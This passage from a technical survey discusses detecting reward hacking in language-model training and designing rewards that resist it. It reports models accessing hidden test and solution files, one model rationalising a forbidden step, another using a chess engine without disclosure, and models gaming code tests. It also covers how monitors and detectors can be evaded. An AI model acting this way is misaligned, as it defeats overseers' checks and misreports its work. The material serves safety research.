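
In contrastive judging, the judge sees a group of transcripts instead of one, so it can compare them. Quan and colleagues report that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that this improved detection on one of the two tool-use datasets.

### Transfer between sources

A judge's accuracy can depend as much on which parts of a transcript it reads as on which model it is. When Quan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the transcripts, a small Qwen judge's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while that of the larger Qwen 3.5 Flash, tested on a smaller set, fell from 0.977 to 0.950. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored only 0.645 when it read the reasoning alone, so most of its evidence came from the answers and actions. It scored 0.958 when it first picked out suspicious excerpts and then judged only those, but 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano picked the excerpts.

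The researchers also fine-tuned the small judge on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each dataset was held out once. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. It rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable scoring rule.

The benefit of training the judge disappeared when the task format changed. A judge trained on free-text responses scored 0.997 on new free-text examples from the same datasets, but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than both chance and the untrained judge's 0.587. A near-perfect score on new examples from familiar datasets may mean that the judge has learned patterns specific to those datasets. A developer who wants to catch new exploits should keep at least one whole source of hacks out of the judge's training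 data.

### Signals inside the reward model

A learned scorer may contain information about hacking that its final score loses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector, called the auditor, to find this information in the activations of the reward model's last layer before the score. They train it against a second model, the hacker, which learns to earn high rewards while evading detection.

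Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of exploits. For each prompt they have a response that people preferred and one that people rejected. They give the hacker's response a suspicion score

S = (1 − C) × G

where G is its reward above the preferred response, divided by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. G is zero if the hacker's response scores lower than the preferred one. C measures direction: it is the cosine of the angle between the move from the rejected response to the preferred one and the move from the rejected response to the hacker's, both in activation space.

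Suppose the rejected, preferred and hacker's responses earn 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so G is 1. If the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in nearly the same direction as the preferred response does, so that C is 0.9, S is only 0.1. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8, and the auditor can use the response as an example of an exploit.

Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The table shows average scores.

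| Scorer | Genuine | Exploit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward alone barely separates the two groups, so capping high rewards would penalise both alike. The auditor separates them well, with error rates of 4% to 9% on each group. However, the genuine responses came from the same collection as the auditor's training examples of good responses, which may make its error rates lower than they would be on other genuine responses. Those error rates would imply an average AUROC of at least 0.88 across the three tasks, but the paper reports 0.82 in another test. The auditor's performance evidently depends on which responses it is tested on.

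The auditor also transfers poorly between some kinds of hack. When trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it detected excessive length with an AUROC of about 0.76, and training on excessive length to detect sycophancy gave a similar result. Transfer to or from cheating on code tests gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

The researchers then used the auditor in training by multiplying each reward by

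Aᵞ

where A is the auditor's estimate that the response is genuine and γ sets the severity. With γ at 2 and the averages in the table, a genuine response keeps 0.72 of reward and an exploit keeps 0.04. In the code task, this reduced the share of responses that gamed the tests from 56.9% to 18.4% for a Llama model. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses reduced it only to 32.3%. The model had gamed 3.8% of tests before reinforcement learning, so the auditor left much of the problem in place.

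The method requires a frozen reward model whose activations the developer can read, so it does not apply when the reward comes from a rule that counts tags or a program that runs tests. It can also miss exploits that resemble what people preferred in the original data, since those preferences may be flawed.

### Signals inside the model being trained

Activations in the policy could reveal a hack while the model is still writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. Their monitor works as follows:

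1. Record the activations in the model's last four layers at every token.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a few features from a long list, to make the patterns easier to separate.
3. Train a simple classifier on each layer to tell the hacking version from the ordinary one.
4. For a new response, average the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and flag it if the result is at least 0.5.

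The researchers also tested the monitor on model versions it had never seen, trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. With GPT-4o's labels as the reference, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across these versions and the ones trained only on hacking examples. The average probability it assigned to hacking generally rose with the share of hacking examples.

These results do not establish that the monitor detects individual hacks. Its training labels record which version of the model wrote each token, not whether the response contains a hack, so the monitor may partly be detecting traces of a particular fine-tuning dataset. A hacking version sometimes answers honestly, and a useful monitor should not flag those answers. GPT-4o also mislabels some responses, so when the monitor correctly flags a hack that GPT-4o missed, the flag is counted as a false positive.

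In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that read only the first few hundred tokens could therefore work for one model and fail for another. Wilhelm and colleagues recommend using the activations as an early warning and checking the finished response by other means.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

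A training log contains thousands of responses with their scores, but it seldom shows when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that makes the starting point known by planting a bias in the judge. The reward is

R = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself and a particular layout.

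The researchers place the onset at the first training step where two smoothed measures both pass a threshold. One is the average gap between the biased and ordinary rewards, and the other is the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range. The gap is half the share of responses that collect the bonus, so this onset marks when the model starts to exploit the bias rather than when its work gets worse.

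They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, using each feature once for general instructions and once for health questions. Hacking began in six of them, between steps 68 and 478. Any onset a detector reports in the other two is a false alarm.

Models exploited a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in good responses with the odds in bad ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses. In the general-instruction runs, self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and was exploited from step 478, while the planted words had a ratio of 1.09 and were exploited from step 116. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training on the honest part of the reward makes such a feature more common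 before the model has learned to exploit it.

Hacks seem to spread faster after onset when the model can produce them easily. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the required layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

The researchers built an agent to find the onset of hacking without knowing the bias. It reads the step, prompt, response and total score of logged rollouts, and can inspect examples, run calculations and cite evidence for the step it chooses. The researchers then compare that step with the known onset. Planted biases make this comparison possible but also simplify the task. A real judge may have many overlapping biases, and slight exploitation of several would be less obvious than a model starting to add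 blessings to its responses.

### Planting hacks in the environment

Testing detectors for agents also requires known hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant opportunities to cheat and use software, rather than a judge, to record when an agent takes one. They added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. It might contain the solution, game code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's private instructions. Across 12 models, agents used at least one planted hack in 17.2% of trajectories on average, with rates for individual models from 8.5% to 28.5%. By type of hack, rates ranged from 3.8% for editing an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting bugs, so testing a detector on only one kind of hack is a narrow test.

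In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the idea to 89 realistic programming and terminal tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every access to those files. For three of their five instructions, the table shows the share of completed runs in which the model accessed the files.

| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
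|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Both papers use the planted hacks to compare models, but the same records could test a detector. A judge would read the transcripts without the access logs, and the logs would show which hacks it missed. The team released 2,225 transcripts from the terminal tasks. Under the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so a judge that read only the end of a transcript would often miss them.

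The logs record only access to exploits that the researchers planted, so a transcript with no recorded access may still contain a different exploit. If a judge flags such a transcript, someone has to read it before counting the flag as a false alarm.

A recorded access is not always clearly cheating either. The terminal paper says the folder's readme indicates that agents should not explore it, but the readme text reproduced in the paper only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution script and reasoned that running a file was different from reading it. Both count as hacks in the logs, although Claude Opus 5 broke no stated rule and disclosed what it had done.

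### When people disagree about the label

A small experiment with GPT-6 Astra shows how much the label "reward hacking" can depend on the wording of a task. The model played White against a strong chess program, with a chess engine available on the computer. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability to play chess". *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports that, in a repeat of an earlier test, Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message.

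Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition, which required the judgments being tested to come from the model's own thinking. In all five runs, Astra read the definition, didn't use the engine and lost the game. With only five runs, the true rate of engine use could be as high as about 45%, still far below 20 out of 20. With "your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" and no definition, Astra used the engine in one of ten runs.

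Hoang concludes that Astra may have misread an ambiguous task rather than knowingly broken a rule, since developers train such models to use tools. The experiment only partly supports this. The definition also told the model to rely on its own mind, which nearly forbids using the engine, so the model may have been following a clearer rule rather than correcting a misunderstanding. Brendan Long objected in a comment that the original behaviour is dangerous either way, because people using an AI system in practice cannot try every wording to find the one that works.

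The disagreement is partly about two different labels, specification gaming and knowing cheating. The engine games count as specification gaming under the definition used since Krakovna and colleagues, regardless of what Astra understood, because they satisfied the scoring rule and defeated the purpose of a chess test. Showing that the model cheated knowingly requires further evidence, such as reasoning that acknowledges the rule or a breach of an explicit ban. If datasets recorded the two judgments separately, developers could test whether a detector finds unwanted behaviour, deliberate rule-breaking or both.

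## Reward designs that remove the trade-off

In a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a wrong answer, so *What Broke & Why* calls this design "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". Designers can reduce the easy components' weights or change the formula so that easy points count only under certain conditions.

### Scoring the guesser again

In the earlier multiple-choice example, honest reasoning scored 30% for correctness, 80% for format and 50% for brevity, while guessing scored 25%, 100% and 100%. The table shows the rewards for both under other formulas, where c, f and b stand for correctness, format and brevity. Most of these formulas depend on which scores occur together in one response, so the calculations assume that correctness and format are each 0 or 1, that they occur independently, and that every honest response scores exactly 0.5 for brevity.

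| Design | Reward | Honest reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | c + 0.3f + 0.2b | 0.640 | 0.750 |
| Gate | c × (1 + 0.3f + 0.2b) | 0.402 | 0.375 |
| Product | c × f × b | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| Minimum | lowest of c, f and b | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| Cap | c + (0.3f + 0.2b, at most 0.1) | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| Veto | weighted sum, or 0 if there is no reasoning | 0.640 | 0 |
| Constraint | c, if f averages at least 0.8 and b at least 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.250 |

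A gate gives the format and brevity bonuses only when the answer is right. Honest reasoning now scores higher than guessing, but only narrowly. Its right answers earn an average bonus of 0.34, and it would score lower than guessing if that average fell below 0.25, which could happen if the model solved problems mainly in long, untidy responses. The gate also lowers the accuracy that honest reasoning needs to outscore guessing, from 41% to 28%.

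Combining the components with a product or a minimum worsens the trade-off, because a right answer with reasoning loses half its reward for length while a lucky guess loses nothing. Both formulas suit components that are all essential, such as the steps of a proof, and PURE uses its minimum rule in this way.

With the cap, both strategies earn the full 0.1 bonus, so their rewards differ only by accuracy. But a badly formatted honest response also earns 0.1, so the reward no longer trains the model to use the format. The cap has to be low, because it isn't enough for every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. That was already true of the original bonuses, which added up to at most 0.5, and guessing still had the higher average reward. Group normalisation can also undo the effect of a cap when all the answers in a group tie on correctness.

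### Vetoes

A veto sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails a check. *CARE* (2026), a method for training with rubrics, writes it as

R = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

where r is the ordinary rubric score and each s is 1 if the response passes an anti-hacking criterion and 0 if it fails. The table assumes a check that catches every guess and no honest response. A much weaker check would do, because catching 15% of guesses is enough to put honest reasoning ahead. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 failed even when the check caught half of them.

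*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a response no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. Repetition loops and mixed languages also cancel the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups its criteria, and a response that fails one criterion loses only that group's points.

A veto treats a hack like any other failure, whereas the audits described earlier worked best when they reversed the reward of caught hacks.

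### When the bonus weight stops mattering

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that a gate can work for any positive bonus weight, under conditions that the guessing example does not meet. Their model has a hard primary reward, such as correctness, and an easy auxiliary one, such as brevity. A policy can respond in two ways:

- The easy way always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one too with probability η.
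- The hard way earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

If the two rewards are added, the easy way's average total is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) higher than the hard way's. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the easy way averages 1.10 and the hard way 1.01, although the hard way gives a right answer 91% of the time and the easy way only 10%. The paper proves that an idealised version of GRPO then converges to the easy way from any starting point. The same holds for every rule for combining the rewards that treats them alike and scores one success above none.

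With a gate and a bonus weight of w, the easy way earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.1w and the hard way earns 0.91 + 0.1w. The hard way scores higher at any weight because both ways earn the two rewards together equally often, so the bonus terms cancel. Guessing on a multiple-choice exam breaks this equality, because all the guesser's right answers are also short and tidy. The weight therefore still matters on tasks where guessing often succeeds.

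Gating performed much better than summing in the experiments. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a brevity reward. Within four attempts, the model solved 58.1% of problems when trained with the gate and 22.0% when trained with the sum. The gated model's responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Lowering the auxiliary reward's weight in the sum delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

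Their method, Trust-Anchored Gating, also chooses which reward should act as the gate. It trains briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the assumption that shortcuts cause large changes. It picked correctness in every setting they tested. A reward that the model already satisfies or cannot learn would presumably also cause little change, so a developer who knows which reward matters most has no reason to choose the gate this way.

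### GDPO with a gated length reward

Liu and colleagues also tested a gated length reward in their GDPO experiments on DeepSeek-R1-7B, where lowering the length weight had made little difference until it reached 0.25. The model received this reward only for correct answers within the 4,000-token limit. The table compares the gated reward with the original length reward at the highest and lowest weights. Reducing the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 is equivalent to quadrupling the correctness weight, because normalisation removes the overall scale.

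| Method | Length reward | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Accuracy, five benchmarks | Over limit, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | Original | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | Original | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Gated | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
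| GDPO | Original | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Original | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| GDPO | Gated | 1.0 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | Gated | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points and the lower weight raised it by 1.6. Only gated runs finished above the untrained model on AIME. The gate allowed more long responses, but still far fewer than before training. It probably improved accuracy by removing the reward for brevity on problems the model had not solved.

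The gate was less useful with GRPO. At full weight, it caused many more responses to exceed the limit without improving average accuracy, and it clearly helped only when combined with a lower weight. Liu and colleagues also argue that weights have more predictable effects with a gate. The GRPO results fit this claim, as the share of long AIME responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. But with GDPO, the share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at a weight of 0.75 and then barely changed.

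Other length designs rely on the same condition. *Think Right* (2025) pays for brevity only when the answer is right, after an early experiment in which simply favouring shorter responses sharply reduced accuracy. *SmartThinker* (2026) deals with a remaining problem, which is that a long right answer can fall below its group's average and become less likely. If long right answers carry a negative length score and wrong answers a score of zero, the length weight λ must satisfy

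λ ≤ share of wrong answers / (mean length score − lowest length score)

If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the mean length score is −0.2, and the lowest is −0.7, then λ, the weight on the length score, can be at most 0.5 without giving a right answer a negative signal. When every answer is right, the limit is zero, even though shorter answers carry the least risk on those problems. DRPO, described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), avoids this limit by weighting right answers by length only relative to one another, so all of them keep a positive signal.

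### Crediting reasoning only when the code passes

A gate can also protect a learned scorer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, trained a reward model to judge the reasoning that precedes a program. They combined it with two checks:

R = format + pass + pass × reasoning

Here format and pass are each 0 or 1, and reasoning runs from 0 to 1. Pass is 1 only if the program passes every test. A well-formatted program that fails any test therefore earns 1, whatever its reasoning score, and one that passes them all earns between 2 and 3.

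Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 50.4% on the coding benchmarks before training. Training raised the average to 54.9% without the reasoning score and 57.4% with it. On mathematics, a related model reached 48.0% without the reasoning score and 51.5% with it. The reasoning score also gives the model something to learn from when every program in a group passes.

A later version of the paper, which renames the method ReCode, compares the gate with two looser formulas. One adds the reasoning score directly, and the other multiplies it by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the gate on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 steps, and direct addition did worst. With direct addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the code stopped improving.

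This gate doesn't cover the format point, which is worth as much as passing the tests. It also has no effect once a program passes, so a model can still gain reward by writing the kind of reasoning the scorer overrates. The damage should be smaller in that case, because the program works.

In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) ran a similar comparison on mathematical proofs, using a language model to judge both the proof's validity and the quality of its reasoning. Accuracy was 45.65% when wrong answers earned nothing, 41.30% when they earned partial credit and 39.13% with a plain sum. With the plain sum, 34.2% of wrong responses received high marks for reasoning. The order agrees with Fan and colleagues' result, but the evidence is weak because the dataset is small. It has 151 problems, of which 105 were used for training, so giving wrong answers nothing probably led to only two more correct proofs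 than partial credit and three more than the plain sum.

### Constraints with adjustable multipliers

Constrained optimisation gives each secondary component a target instead of a fixed weight. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to composite reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They measured quality with an average of other text measures in place of human judgment. As training raised either reward, quality first improved and then declined. They call the turning point a proxy point and try to stop each component there.

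The training objective is

v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the average component rewards, θ₁ and θ₂ are their proxy points, and v₀ is the main objective. The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ act as weights that change during training. Each one rises while its component is below target and falls once the component is above it. In the version that performed best, v₀ rewarded staying close to the original model, and a multiplier could turn negative to push a component back down.

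This version finished with higher quality than ordinary PPO with tuned weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. But setting the targets 10% too high or too low reduced quality. The best pair of targets differed from the two proxy points measured separately, because the rewards were correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues found the targets either through several training runs or by searching during a single run, and both approaches required some access to the true measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reran the method with a single language-model reward and chose the most cautious of several estimated proxy points.

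Most recent successors set a budget or a minimum instead of looking for the point where a reward component stops tracking quality. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises task reward while keeping average length within a token budget. PALU, the method in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), shortens responses while keeping performance above a threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum scores for secondary preferences.

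*When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of video reasoning, gives a simple update for a length multiplier:

new λ = λ + 0.01 × (average length − target) / target

with λ kept between 0 and 5. If responses average 5,000 tokens and the target is 2,500, λ rises by 0.01 per step. Once responses are shorter than the target, λ falls and the pressure for brevity eases, whereas a fixed weight would keep pushing.

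A constraint on an average still lets a policy trade some accuracy for brevity. In the multiple-choice example, suppose the developer requires an average brevity of 75%, which honest reasoning alone cannot meet. A policy that guesses on half the questions meets it exactly, with an accuracy of 27.5%. In tests by Li and colleagues, constrained training also lost substantial accuracy. PALU's formulation is safer in this respect because its constraint protects performance itself.

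*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead shifts weight during training towards components that lag, fluctuate or stall. The paper reports better balance and better task performance than with fixed weights. However, the reward at each step is still a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness.

### What the gate costs

Gating brings back the sparse signal that led designers to add components. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem, 72% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups under a fully gated reward. This is partly a benefit, because without the gate it would learn only format and brevity from them. Tu and colleagues reduce the problem by including solutions to easier sub-questions in the training prompts and leaving them out at test time.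 *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* reports faster and more stable training when the reward moves between all-or-nothing and continuous scores, though continuous scores can restore partial credit for wrong answers.

A gate also raises the value of fooling the correctness check. In the multiple-choice example, a wrong answer that passes the check earns up to 1.5. If caught, it earns 0.5 under the sum and zero under the gate. Honest reasoning loses its narrow lead if the check accepts 2.4% of the guesser's wrong answers and none of the honest reasoner's. Tu and colleagues' gate is a language model's verdict on a proof, so it has the weaknesses of language-model judges. Developers should therefore audit the gate more strictly than any reward component that depends on it.

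Thresholds need tuning too. *AALC* (2025) phases in its length reward as validation accuracy approaches a target, and another parameter sets how late this happens. Beigi and colleagues found that the best severity for their detector-based gate was 2 for flattery and excessive length but 3 for cheating on code tests. Higher settings reduced hacking further but began to suppress good responses. Penalising what a detector flags can also teach a model to evade the detector rather than stop the behaviour, so developers should keep some detectors out of the reward.

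### Limits on drift from the starting model

Most of these designs can be combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's responses. If training maximises reward minus β times this divergence, the best policy gives each way of responding a probability proportional to

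starting probability × exp(average reward / β)

Suppose the starting model guesses 1% of the time and guessing gets 0.11 more reward than not guessing, as it does under the weighted sum. With β at 0.1, the odds of guessing triple, so the model guesses about 3% of the time. With β at 0.01, the odds grow about 60,000-fold and the model guesses almost every time.

The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it also holds back improvements. Under the gate, honest reasoning leads by only 0.027 in reward, and a β of 0.1 would multiply its odds by 1.3. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends tighter limits on drift, bounded rewards and early stopping to keep training within the range where a proxy is reliable. Bounded rewards matter because a drift penalty can fail when a scorer makes rare but enormous errors, which let a policy gain a large reward from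 a very small change. Li and colleagues also note this weakness in their review of earlier work.

Reasoning runs often use little or no drift penalty. Liu and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.0005 in their mathematics experiments, and Fan and colleagues removed it. In such runs, the reward formula and the correctness check have to provide nearly all the protection against reward hacking.
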